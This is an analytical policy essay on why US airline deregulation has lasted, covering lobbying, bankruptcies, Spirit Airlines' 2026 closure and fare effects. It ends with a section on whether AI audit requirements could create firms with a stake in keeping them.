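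Another difference makes the comparison less favourable to Patashnik's theory. If the government pays wheat farmers $1 a bushel, a low-cost farmer who grows 10,000 bushels gets $10,000, and so does a high-cost neighbour who grows the same amount. Neither loses when the other gets paid, because taxpayers provide the money. A subsidy can lead farmers to grow more and push the price down, but each of them is still better off taking it. A minimum air fare, by contrast, moves passengers from one airline to another. Farmers could therefore have become as varied as the airlines and still have agreed about subsidies.

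Airlines also agree when the government offers money. As Margaret Blair describes, the September 2001 aid law compensated them for losses from the federal order that grounded their planes for several days, and from the fall in traffic through the end of the year. High-cost and low-cost airlines had all suffered these losses. The loan guarantees in the same law went to low-fare airlines too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that defended the programme, pointed out that America West, Frontier, ATA and Aloha had all won approval, while US Airways was the only traditional network airline to do so.

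So the airlines did get cash grants, as farmers had. This fits Levine's argument better than the idea that competition had become a principle nobody would violate. Firms with different costs can share a cash grant, but a control on fares or routes forces them to fight over who benefits.

### Simpler explanations

One possible reason regulation never returned, which has little to do with divisions among the airlines, is that nobody was left to run it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), treat the CAB's closure as "dismantling", the most robust kind of institutional change. They contrast it with "layering", where Congress puts new rules on top of old ones and the two sets conflict. An agency gives people who lose from a reform somewhere to take their complaints, and it has experienced staff who can draft proposals and want to keep their jobs.

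The CAB's absence probably discouraged proposals to restore regulation, but it can't have been decisive. The Board stayed open until the end of 1984, through the airlines' first large losses, and did not restore the old controls. After it closed, the Department of Transportation still decided whether airlines were fit to fly, and Robson feared it could use that power to keep out cheap rivals. Congress can also create an agency quickly. In 2001, less than two weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set up a board to issue loan guarantees to airlines.

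Low fares are a stronger explanation. If regulation returned in the example above, 150,000 people would pay $30 more, a total of $4.5 million, and the 50,000 who stopped flying would lose perhaps another $750,000. Each traveller's loss would still be small, but a family of four would see its next holiday go up by $120 and could blame Congress. Most travellers under the CAB had never seen the lower fare, so they didn't know what they were missing. In Peltzman's terms, people outside the favoured group become more likely to oppose the regulator.

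Ontario's experience suggests that prices matter a great deal to whether deregulation lasts. The province opened its electricity market to competition, and when that failed, a consumer backlash helped bring back regulation, according to research that Landy and Levin summarise. If air fares had jumped in 1979 and stayed high, airline deregulation might have been reversed too, however divided the airlines were.

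Popularity is also part of Levine's explanation, since he says that the airlines lacked the cohesion to undo a *popular* law. A united industry can often get a favour that voters don't notice, such as a tax break, but it needs much more support to raise a price that millions of people pay. Popularity doesn't explain everything, because travellers had many complaints about delays, crowding and fares at hubs, and airlines with a common plan could have tried to use them.

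Agreement among experts also helped keep regulation from returning, but it mattered less than it had in 1978. GAO still opposed re-regulation in its 2006 pension study, but by then some experts had changed their minds about the original case for deregulation. The former reformer who wrote in The American Prospect called the studies showing no advantage for big airlines "superficial". World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 percent less than American or United, but it still failed because the advantages of size were in marketing and hubs.

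Many of the critics, however, wanted more competition, and an agency like the CAB would have given them less. In *Reshaping Competition Policy for the US Airline Industry*, Moss (2025) blames the mergers of 2005 to 2015 for leaving four airlines with outsized control of the market, and looks to competition policy for the remedy. Experts who disagree about mergers can still agree that the government shouldn't set fares. But expert agreement can't be enough on its own to preserve a reform, because economists also broadly supported the 1986 tax reform, and Congress filled the tax code with loopholes again.

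### Relief from other places

Airlines in trouble also had easier ways to get help than restoring regulation. They could merge with a rival, ask for aid, or use bankruptcy, which requires no vote in Congress, to cut wages and pass pensions to the federal insurer. If bankruptcy lets the high-cost airline in the example reduce its costs from $140 to $115 a passenger, it goes from losing $2 million to earning $500,000 at the present fare.

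After this relief, the airline would still like the $150 minimum fare. With its lower costs and 120,000 passengers, it would earn $4.2 million under the minimum, $3.7 million more than without it and a larger gain than before. But if a bill has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, it is worth only about $185,000 to the airline, which has little reason to spend more than that on lobbying. An airline that is losing money can also make a more sympathetic case to Congress than one that has recovered.

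Bankruptcy further divided the old airlines politically. It helped some before others, so airlines with the same history and similar problems no longer had similar costs. GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2005) treated the bankruptcies as symptoms of deeper problems in the industry. In GAO's 2005 summary of the debate, critics argued that United and US Airways had gained a cost advantage by getting rid of their pension obligations, and that this might push other airlines to do the same. American, which had stayed out of bankruptcy, now had to compete with old rivals whose costs a court had reduced.

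Airline regulation may never have been restored simply because Congress rarely undoes anything. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a new federal spending programme has a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and that the chance then slowly declines. At a constant 1 percent, a programme has a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years and a 62 percent chance of surviving 48, the time that has passed since 1978. Deregulation isn't a spending programme, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a reform with no special protection would have had a decent chance of lasting this long.

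Inertia is least convincing as an explanation for the years when Congress was already passing major airline laws. In 2001 and 2020 it acted within weeks, the airlines were desperate, and members could attach whatever conditions they liked. *The Approach of Re-Regulation*, an essay on the 2001 law, describes the law's power over routes as more intrusive than its caps on salaries. Yet neither law fixed fares or kept out new airlines. The popularity of low fares and the divisions among airlines help explain why, but inertia and the missing agency don't, because Congress was prepared to overcome both.

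The two remaining explanations are hard to separate because competition lowered fares and divided the airlines at the same time. To separate them, we would need an industry in which competition kept prices low but left the firms much alike. I suspect that low fares did more to stop re-regulation from getting started, and that the divisions mattered more in the worst slumps, when a united industry might have persuaded Congress to accept higher fares to save it.

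### Did low-cost airlines fight for the reform?

A firm that depended on a reform could protect it by testifying, paying lobbyists and organising allies, or just by refusing to join a campaign against it. There is good evidence that the airlines divided, but much less evidence that the newcomers actively defended open competition.

Landy and Levin make the strongest claim that deregulation's beneficiaries actively defended it. They describe a coalition of newcomers such as Southwest, Midway and JetBlue, together with United, Delta and their unionised workers, who had come to believe that competition served them better. This coalition "proved too strong" for opponents of the reform. But Landy and Levin give no lobbying records, and some facts fit their account poorly. JetBlue did not start flying until 2000, and Midway had gone out of business before their book appeared. The machinists' union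 had also dissented from the 1993 commission's report, which suggests it was not a satisfied supporter of competition.

They also see the government's refusal to guarantee a loan to United as a sign of how firmly the principle of competition was established. Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, whose district they give as United's home, pressed for the guarantee and failed. His failure shows that a powerful patron could not simply order a rescue. But the loan board was enforcing the terms of an aid programme, which is quite different from a general commitment to leave airlines alone.

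The clearest lobbying by a firm with a large stake came before the passenger law, when Federal Express worked with congressional committees on the 1977 freight bill. By 2001 the company had revenues of more than $22 billion, and Bailey thinks its overnight business could not have succeeded without freight deregulation. It had strong reason to defend the freight law but less reason to care about passenger fares, because Congress could have regulated fares again without regulating freight.

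The evidence is thinner after 1978. Southwest's chief executive and a Federal Express official had votes on the 1993 commission, which did not recommend re-regulation. AirTran's chief executive is on the witness list of a 2001 U.S. Senate hearing, along with United's chief executive, Kahn and Levine. This shows that low-cost airlines had access to policymakers in Washington, but it is weak evidence of how anyone used that access.

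Newcomers also asked for government help when it suited them, as the start-ups of the late 1990s did. Dempsey held his post at Frontier's parent company while attacking deregulation in print. He says he wrote as an academic, so we can't infer from the article what Frontier wanted. But his position there suggests that Frontier, a low-cost airline, did not expect its directors to champion the reform.

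Some of the most explicit defenders of deregulation were not airlines and would have lost little business if regulation had returned. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argues in *Re-regulating Airlines Won't Fly* that controls would take the country back to "thousand-dollar airline tickets". Former CAB officials such as Kahn, Levine and Robson spent decades answering proposals to restore regulation.

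Low-cost airlines may have seen no need to lobby, because no bill came close to threatening them. Legislators may also have left the idea of restoring regulation alone because they expected Southwest to fight it, in which case the newcomers protected the reform without leaving any record of it. The summer of 2010 would be a good period to check, because two committee chairmen were then openly threatening to restore something like the CAB. If Southwest and JetBlue lobbied against it and the legacy carriers did not, that would support the dependent-firm explanation. If the legacy carriers also opposed it, Patashnik's point about investments would look stronger. Until somebody checks, the evidence supports Levine's modest claim that the losers could not unite, but it doesn't show whether the winners ever had to fight.

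### When a reform is likely to last

Analysts usually consider politics only when they ask whether a proposal can pass. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts should also ask whether it will build support or undermine itself after it passes. The airline case suggests what to look for, but it doesn't provide a formula, because Patashnik's book covers only a handful of reforms and there are more possible causes than cases. In the final chapter of the book that Landy and Levin introduce, Peter Schuck found "a stubborn singularity" in each of its examples. A reform seems more likely to survive under the following conditions.

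- The firms that lose from it differ, and some of them can adapt. Frieden (2026), writing about structural change in general, observes that incumbents fear replacement but do not all face the same threat. Owners of coal, oil and gas stand to lose assets that a shift to clean energy would leave stranded. An airline could move its planes to a hub, so the end of its protected routes did not make them worthless.

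- Restoring the old policy would help some firms at the expense of others. If it only costs taxpayers money, as farm subsidies do, even very different firms can agree to ask for it.

- A few firms get a large stake in the reform, preferably soon. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that the direct beneficiaries of reforms like airline deregulation rarely organise, because each of them gains too little. Spreading the benefits widely can make this worse. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the budget, nobody got enough to care about, and the programme disappeared into another one a few years later. Airline deregulation itself met this condition slowly, since it took its low-cost carriers some fifteen years to become a substantial force.

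- The public gets something early. Medicare was operating within a year of its passage. Social Security began taxing workers in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Congress saw the danger and in 1939 moved the first payments forward to 1940. Kahn's discount fares did the same job for airlines, by reaching travellers before the Act had even passed.

- Congress removes the machinery of the old policy as well as the policy. The 1986 tax reform left in place the procedures through which members had created loopholes, and they soon created more. Federal purchasing is an intermediate case. The reforms of the 1990s abolished a special forum where losing bidders could challenge computer contracts, and they brought in new technology suppliers. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress could still gain more from exposing a scandal than from letting officials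 take sensible risks. As Kelman reports, Patashnik regretted that the reforms had not put the protest lawyers out of business.

- The law passes by a wide margin. Research that Patashnik and Zelizer cite finds that later Congresses are more likely to amend a law when more members voted against it. The airline bill had very few opponents at the end. This is weak protection, though. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, with an extra premium of up to $800 for the richest pensioners. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would have to pay the maximum, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins.

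- The reform works well enough that customers don't turn against it. Britain encouraged workers to move into private pensions from 1986, which created a large business for the companies selling them. Salespeople then misled customers on a large scale. The companies had as much at stake as any low-cost airline, but Parliament still responded in 1995 with stricter regulation of private pensions than Britain had ever had.

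## What happens to the reform when low-cost carriers weaken?

If firms that depend on open competition protect deregulation, the reform should be less secure when those firms are in trouble, as many were in 2026. Spirit Airlines, which sold very cheap tickets and charged separately for almost everything else, closed in May. Frontier, the airline most like it, had been losing money for years. JetBlue lost $257 million in the third quarter, and some of its lenders hired advisers in case it could not repay them.

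### Four large airlines

America West bought US Airways in 2005, Delta bought Northwest in 2008, United merged with Continental in 2010, and Southwest took over AirTran in 2011. American and US Airways merged in 2013. Of the ten trunk carriers still flying in 1979, only American, Delta and United remained.

These three and Southwest have most of the domestic market, but their combined share has hardly changed since the mergers. They had 68.5 percent of domestic passenger miles in 2012, counting US Airways as part of American, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The National Consumers League's *Consumer Advocates Regulatory Reform RFI Comments* (2025) puts their share at 68 percent for the year to April 2025, or roughly 80 percent with the regional airlines that fly for them.

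Chris Sununu, president of the large airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, gave the House Judiciary Committee different figures in June 2026. He said the big network airlines (now American, Delta and United) carried 89 percent of domestic passengers in 1979 and 54 percent in 2025. Both sets of figures can be right, partly because Southwest is one of the four largest airlines and also counts as a low-cost carrier.

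*Examining Competition in America's Skies* (Pinkerton, 2025) argues on behalf of the same association that national market shares are misleading because airlines compete route by route. The association counts any airline that carries at least 5 percent of a route's passengers as a competitor on that route. By that measure, the average route had 2.44 competitors in 1979 and about 3.5 in recent years. But the association's 2025 and 2026 testimony also shows that competition fell slightly in the year before Spirit closed.

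| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passengers flying with the big network airlines | 52% | 54% |
| Average number of competitors on a route | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Passengers on routes with at least four competitors | 51% | 49% |
| Passengers on routes with only one airline | 5% | 5.5% |

The changes are small but all in the same direction. The count also gives Spirit and Delta equal weight, although Southwest's record suggests that an airline's costs affect fares more than the number of airlines does.

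### What still keeps newcomers out

The 1978 Act let any fit American airline fly any domestic route, but to use LaGuardia, Kennedy or Reagan National airports, an airline also needs slots, which are rights to take off or land at particular times. An airline can generally keep a slot by using it at least 80 percent of the time, so the established airlines give up few of them.

Gates are a problem at many more airports. Sununu argues that access has improved because large and medium-sized hubs must have plans to promote competition, and many leases now let the airport take back gates for other airlines. But Hurt and Minshew (2026) reported in *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes* that Spirit's Atlanta gates were still tied up in bankruptcy proceedings a month after the airline stopped flying.

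Low-cost carriers also asked the Federal Aviation Administration for easier access to Spirit's slots, according to ch-aviation's *LCCs ask US FAA to facilitate access to ex-Spirit slots*. The start-ups of the 1990s had also wanted the government's help against larger rivals, but they wanted limits on how far those rivals could cut fares. Help with slots would instead let more airlines compete.

Foreign airlines can't compete on domestic American routes. A British airline can fly passengers from London to New York, but it can't sell them a ticket from New York to Chicago. It also can't buy control of an American airline, because Americans must hold at least 75 percent of the voting shares. Alfred Kahn wanted to let foreign airlines in. The Cato Institute points to Ryanair, which in 2012 had more than 300 planes, made about $500 million and specialised in the short trips that American airlines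 were cutting.

Large foreign airlines might not compete, since many already have alliances with American, Delta or United. Foreign low-cost carriers such as Ryanair would have more reason to try. The ban therefore protects some airlines that praise competition from foreign rivals. Cato names the established airlines and the unions as powerful lobbies for the ban, with support from many airports and from the military, which relies on American-owned airlines for extra transport in emergencies.

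### Cheap seats on expensive airlines

The old airlines had long matched newcomers' fares on a few seats, using rules such as a required Saturday-night stay to keep business travellers from buying them. They later introduced basic economy, a simpler method that makes the cheap ticket less pleasant, for example by restricting changes or seat choice. United can now offer Spirit's price and still charge more to customers who dislike the restrictions.

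Shye Gilad, a former airline captain who teaches at Georgetown University, thinks the big airlines' pricing systems have taken away one of the few built-in advantages budget airlines still had. He made the point to Yamat (2026), whose article *Spirit Airlines apologizes to all the Americans who can’t afford any summer* also describes how the big airlines earn money from premium cabins, company travel contracts and loyalty schemes. Banks, for instance, buy frequent-flyer points to give to their credit-card customers.

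This extra income matters most when fuel prices jump. Suppose a flight burns 2,000 gallons and carries 160 people. If fuel goes from $2.12 to $4.16 a gallon, as it did between February and May 2026, the flight costs $4,080 more, or about $25 a passenger. To cover that, a budget airline that collects $100 from each passenger has to raise its prices by 25 percent. A network airline that collects an average of $250 has to raise them by only 10 percent, and can get much of that from people in the expensive seats.

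JetBlue and Southwest have also gone after customers who pay more, so low-cost carriers have less in common than the name suggests. Allegiant, which flies holidaymakers from small airports where it has few direct competitors, made $42.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. In May it completed its purchase of Sun Country, another budget airline, for about $1.5 billion.

### How Spirit closed

Spirit had combined low fares with high profit margins, but it struggled after the pandemic. Frontier offered to buy it in 2022. JetBlue offered more and that July agreed to pay $3.8 billion.

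The Justice Department sued to stop the deal, arguing that Spirit forced other airlines, including JetBlue, to lower their fares. JetBlue planned to refit Spirit's planes in its own style, with fewer seats, so the merger would have removed the cheapest competitor from many routes. A federal judge, William Young, blocked it in January 2024. Reason recounts that he wrote "this one's for you" to Spirit's loyal customers in his ruling.

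Spirit filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025. It turned down another offer from Frontier, and talks that reopened in December 2025 ended without a deal. Early in 2026, at least two major airlines expected Spirit to close within days.

The United States went to war with Iran in late February, and fuel prices nearly doubled. In April the administration discussed lending Spirit up to $500 million in return for as much as 90 percent of the company. Axios' *Spirit Airlines bailout?* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to protect Spirit's 17,000 jobs. Pilot and flight attendant unions supported a rescue. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, called it a poor use of taxpayers' money, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked what the public would get in return.

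Spirit stopped flying on 2 May, after 34 years. Its lawyer apologised in court to "those Americans who may now be priced entirely out".

### Fares and seats afterwards

Fares rose nearly everywhere, but they rose more on Spirit's old routes. *The Spirit holiday fare deficit* (Elliott, 2026) reports figures from the data company Cirium for the year after June 2025. The median rise was 25.3 percent on the 1,126 city pairs that Spirit had served and 18.3 percent on about 37,000 others. The difference of seven percentage points is a rough estimate of how much Spirit's closure raised fares on those routes.

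That estimate could be too high. Spirit tended to fly where fares were already low, and if every airline adds $20 for fuel, a $100 fare rises by 20 percent and a $200 fare by only 10 percent. The estimate could also be too low, because Spirit was already in trouble by June 2025 and had less influence on fares than it once did.

Engine, a business travel company, got a smaller number from federal ticket data, attributing about one percentage point of a 16 percent national rise in fares in the spring to Spirit's exit. Engine found that the airlines left on Spirit's routes kept their own prices roughly flat, and that the average went up because the cheapest seats had gone. Suppose 200 people on a route pay Spirit $60 and 800 people pay other airlines $150, for an average of $132. When Spirit closes, the average rises almost 14 percent to $150, even though no other airline has raised its fares.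 The 200 people who paid $60 bear the whole cost, and some of them stay home.

Visual Approach, an aviation consultancy, expected worse. It found that in the year to June 2025, other airlines had charged much less on routes where they faced Spirit, and it concluded that this pressure was now gone. Engine's spring figures cover at most the first weeks after the shutdown, which may have been too soon for rivals to raise their fares. Engine also found that on routes Spirit had not flown, fares rose by 21 percent in Detroit and 19 percent in Las Vegas, the two big cities that relied most on Spirit. Fares in Chicago rose by about 10 percent. This suggests that Spirit had held down fares on nearby routes too, as Southwest did, though two cities are weak evidence.

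Other airlines replaced some of the lost seats quickly. Frontier had been preparing for Spirit's failure for months, and in one week in May it added 3 million seats to its summer schedule, according to Fortune (2026). On 339 of Spirit's routes, competitors had replaced 48 percent of its seats for June to August, but total capacity was still 8.8 percent lower than the year before, according to Aviation Week's *Spirit’s Exit Drives Growth For Frontier And JetBlue* (2026).

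So free entry still worked to some extent, and the new seats came partly from other low-cost carriers. Those seats filled a gap for travellers, but a firm that depends on open competition can also gain a good deal when another one fails. In October Frontier reported a large increase in what its customers paid. *Frontier reports airfare surge as jet fuel costs pinch consumers* (Cudahy, 2026) attributes the increase to fuel costs and Spirit's disappearance.

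### Who was to blame

Most accounts of Spirit's failure blame the government, but for different things. Reason blames Joe Biden's administration for blocking the merger and Donald Trump's for the war. Warren says the war made the crisis worse. Balint (2026), a Democratic congresswoman's opening statement at the June hearing, blames decades of mergers, weak antitrust enforcement and fuel prices. Barry Biffle, Frontier's former chief executive, says Spirit would have survived if it had accepted Frontier's offer.

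Gary Leff, who writes the blog View from the Wing, thinks JetBlue would have made a mistake by buying Spirit. He believes the purchase needed JetBlue's partnership with American, which would have given JetBlue access to bigger markets, but the Justice Department had already sued to end that partnership.

JetBlue's later results support Leff's doubts about the merger. By the autumn of 2026, JetBlue had about $8.5 billion in debt and lease obligations and was losing money. If it had also borrowed to buy Spirit, which was losing money too, both airlines might have been in bankruptcy by the time fuel prices rose. Even if the merger had gone well, most of Spirit's cheapest seats would have disappeared. The judge could stop JetBlue from removing a low-fare competitor, but antitrust law cannot keep that competitor in business.

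The war probably determined when Spirit closed, but it can't be the main cause, because rivals already expected Spirit to fail. Frontier's merger offers were the most plausible missed chance to save it, since the two airlines had similar planes and customers. But Frontier was also losing money, and the merged airline would still have had to compete with the big airlines' basic fares.

### Two airline lobbies

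The remaining budget airlines asked the government for $2.5 billion in cash. Their trade group, the Association of Value Airlines, estimated that its members would spend that much more on fuel in 2026 than they had forecast. Shepardson reports that the airlines offered the government warrants in return, which it could convert into shares. They also asked Congress to suspend the 7.5 percent ticket tax and a $5.30 charge on each flight segment. Suspending both would have covered about a third of the extra fuel cost. The group complained that the biggest airlines' dominance "has never been greater", according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

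Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy turned down the budget airlines' request for federal aid on the day Spirit closed. Travel Weekly's *DOT secretary opposes federal aid for budget airlines* reports that he thought they could borrow privately and said Congress would have to provide any aid.

The big airlines also opposed the aid. Airlines for America's *A4A Statement on Spirit Airlines Ceasing Operations* (2026) argued that it would punish airlines that had already cut flights, retired old planes and raised fares to cope with higher fuel prices. It added that supporting companies that can't cover their cost of capital "harms competition and consumers". But the association's members had themselves taken federal payroll aid in 2020, and Sununu acknowledged in his testimony that without such help there would probably have been bankruptcies.

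This dispute shows that airlines do not always agree when the government offers money. In 2001 and 2020, nearly all of them had lost passengers and could share in the aid. In 2026, only the budget airlines would have received the $2.5 billion, and they would have used it to compete with the other airlines. The proposed tax holiday, however, would have helped any airline that sold tickets.

It also shows that airlines are still divided, as Levine's explanation for the lack of re-regulation requires. But the division is no longer simply between old airlines and new ones. JetBlue, Southwest, Alaska, FedEx and UPS belong to the same association as American, Delta and United.

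### Who defends the reform now

Airlines for America is the same organisation that fought deregulation in the 1970s, when it was called the Air Transport Association. In September 2025 Pinkerton told a Senate subcommittee on its behalf that the Act had "democratized air travel", and attacked proposals to turn airlines into public utilities. (Sitaraman (2025) made the case for treating them that way in testimony dated the same day.)

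In a 2025 letter to the Department of Transportation, the association also called for "re-deregulation", including an end to rules on disclosing fees. AirlineGeeks' *Inside the Airline Industry's Deregulation Wish List* (2025) reports that it also asked the department to challenge states that try to regulate airlines. The association called a rule on seating children with their parents a "Trojan horse" for re-regulation, the phrase John Robson had used about the 1993 commission's proposal.

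The big airlines have good reason to defend free pricing. In the earlier example of two airlines on one route, a minimum fare of $150 was worth $3.2 million a year to the high-cost airline because it kept a cheaper rival from undercutting it. Suppose the rival closes instead and no other airline replaces it. If rising fares keep deterring travellers at the same rate, the surviving airline does best by charging $190, which brings in about 83,000 passengers and earns it $4.2 million. It no longer needs a minimum fare. A new CAB would be more likely to set a maximum, and if that were $150, the airline would earn only $1.5 million.

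The decline of low-cost carriers weakens the firms that would fight a return to controlled fares, but it also gives the big airlines less reason to want one. Pressure to re-regulate would then come mainly from travellers and from places that have lost flights.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that large airlines now defend the reform themselves. When fuel prices had nearly doubled, the older airlines' association listed the ways its members were coping, such as raising fares and cutting less profitable routes, rather than asking for protection as might have been expected. Under the CAB, airlines would have needed permission to do either. Patashnik's theory that airlines adapt their business to open competition and then want to keep it explains this better than a theory that relies on newcomers like Spirit to defend it.

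This evidence has limits. Testifying carries little risk when no serious bill to control fares is moving through Congress, and praising the 1978 Act is a convenient way to oppose consumer rules. A harder test would be a slump in which American, Delta and United all faced bankruptcy while cheaper airlines kept growing.

The big airlines also have more reason to defend free pricing than free entry. They can tolerate scarce airport slots and a ban on foreign competitors. If low-cost carriers keep failing and nobody can easily replace them, travellers could lose much of what they gained from the 1978 Act even if Congress never amends it.

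Neither party at the June hearing seemed to want a new CAB. The Republican chairman credited the Act with the range of airlines that travellers can choose from (Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald, *Rep. Fitzgerald Chairs Hearing on How Government Regulation Harms Airline Competition*, 2026). Balint complained about mergers and called for tougher antitrust enforcement. The economist Nancy Rose, whose work with Borenstein is a main source on the effects of deregulation, also stressed the need for independent enforcement in her testimony (Rose, 2026).

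The next dispute may well be over a merger. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, approached American about one in 2026 but gave up in April after American "declined to engage", Axios' *Airline megamerger hopes fade, as budget airlines seek Trump help* (2026) reports. Trump had criticised the idea. By November Kirby was interested again, according to ch-aviation's *United CEO says American Airlines merger could get approval*. United and American, counting US Airways as part of American, flew about 37 percent of domestic passenger miles in 2012. A company of that size would lobby hard against fare controls, but it would also give travellers a much better reason to demand them.

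## Which AI safety measures could create firms that depend on them?

The 1978 Act let low-cost carriers sell their own product, cheap seats, on routes that the CAB would have kept closed. AI safety rules can also create firms that would lose business if the rules were repealed, but most of these firms would sell compliance services. They would help AI developers meet a rule or, like auditors, check that the developers had met it.

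Southwest's passengers would have paid more if Congress had brought back controlled fares, so they and the airline both wanted fares to stay deregulated. But an AI auditor's customers are the companies burdened by the rule that requires audits, and many of them would be glad to stop paying.

Any new group of defenders would also start small. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. (The count includes people who worked on driverless vehicles and data centres.)

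### Outside audits

In September 2026 six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. On 3 December they each agreed to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one.

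An external audit checks whether a developer's safety claims and internal controls hold up. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring these audits by law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an AI auditing bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the details. The evaluator would read the developer's latest risk report without redactions, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the main claims. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what it published.

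Several kinds of organisation have already invested in this work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accounting firms are adapting services they already sell. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that EY has developed a framework for dealing with AI at the companies it audits. Schellman, one of the fifty largest American accounting firms, sells accredited checks of AI systems.

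Public figures for what auditing firms earn from AI audits are hard to find, but an invented example shows why a firm's size matters. Suppose six developers each spend $5 million a year on audits, and that a specialist and a giant accounting firm each get $10 million of the total. If the specialist's whole revenue is $12 million, repeal of the audit requirement would cost it five-sixths of its revenue. If the accounting firm's revenue is $10 billion, repeal would cost it a tenth of 1 percent. The specialist would therefore have more reason to lobby against repeal, but it would lack the accounting firm's lobbyists.

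The accountants' lobbying in Washington fits this. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, reports that the large firms and their professional association work together on shared priorities, above all a bill about accounting education. The profession also lobbies on AI assurance, but as one of several issues, including stablecoins and the auditing of federal grants. AI auditing rules therefore have well-connected supporters, but ones that would lose little if the rules were repealed.

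Auditors don't form a single industry yet either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. If the standards body did the testing itself, it could take much of the work from outside firms. Accountants, nonprofits and consultancies might then want different laws, as the airlines did after 1978.

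### Auditors without customers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, describes as the first state AI law to demand independent auditors. It covers developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. (Large developers can have a selfish reason to support such rules, since a fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller rivals.)

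The law creates a small market for audits. Even if a dozen developers qualified, it would require only a dozen audits a year. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in a second stage after that, so no firm yet relies on them for income.

California has begun creating official AI auditors before anybody has to hire one. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on them. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to set, by the start of 2028, the criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result.

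An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two levels of standards, one for complying with the law and a higher one for far exceeding it. The legislature dropped the commission and the two levels, and the Senate accepted the final text by 37 votes to 0.

Other states have been just as willing to pass measures that place little burden on developers. Virginia's two chambers voted 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 to order a study of private verifiers, according to Fathom (2026), the advocacy organisation that sponsored SB 813. Connecticut then passed a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom announced. These majorities resemble the ones for airline deregulation, but they are weaker evidence of how long the laws will last, because the 1978 Act passed by a wide margin even though it took protection away from a powerful industry.

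California's legislators repeatedly put audit requirements into early versions of bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and health care, then removed them before the bills passed or reached their current form. A possible reason appears in a letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common procedures or professional rules.

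Few firms will train auditors until a law creates customers for them, and opponents can call such a law premature until enough auditors exist. California's registry might break this cycle by producing a list of qualified firms. The list could do more for a future audit requirement than any lobbying the firms pay for, because it would remove one of their opponents' better arguments.

Congress is considering a stronger measure. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have made large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is meant to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers", in the words of Fathom's press release. OpenAI backs the act. A federal requirement would give verifiers a more dependable market than one state can, but they would still have very few customers.

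### What the auditors have asked for

The clearest public request for assessor standards from a firm that sells AI audits came in November. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, argued in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord had a serious gap because it called for independent assessments without defining independence or who could carry them out. Desai wanted minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. The article discloses that Schellman sells the services discussed.

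Desai's argument is reasonable, and acting on it would also help Schellman. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, a developer can hire the cheapest. A rule that only accredited firms qualify would remove some of that competition, much as CAB certificates did for airlines. Established auditors might eventually object to new ones, as airlines with certificates could, to protect their licences as much as AI safety.

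The California bill shows how this could begin. In July the committee agreed to give a practising accountant a seat on the proposed commission to represent "the accounting and auditing profession". The commission would have written the procedures for suspending AI auditors, so the accountants would have had a say over their competitors. The committee attributes its changes to feedback from interested groups but doesn't say who asked for the seat, and no accounting body appears on its list of supporters and opponents. The final law has no commission, but it tells the agency to follow existing professional audit standards where practicable, which suits firms that already meet them.

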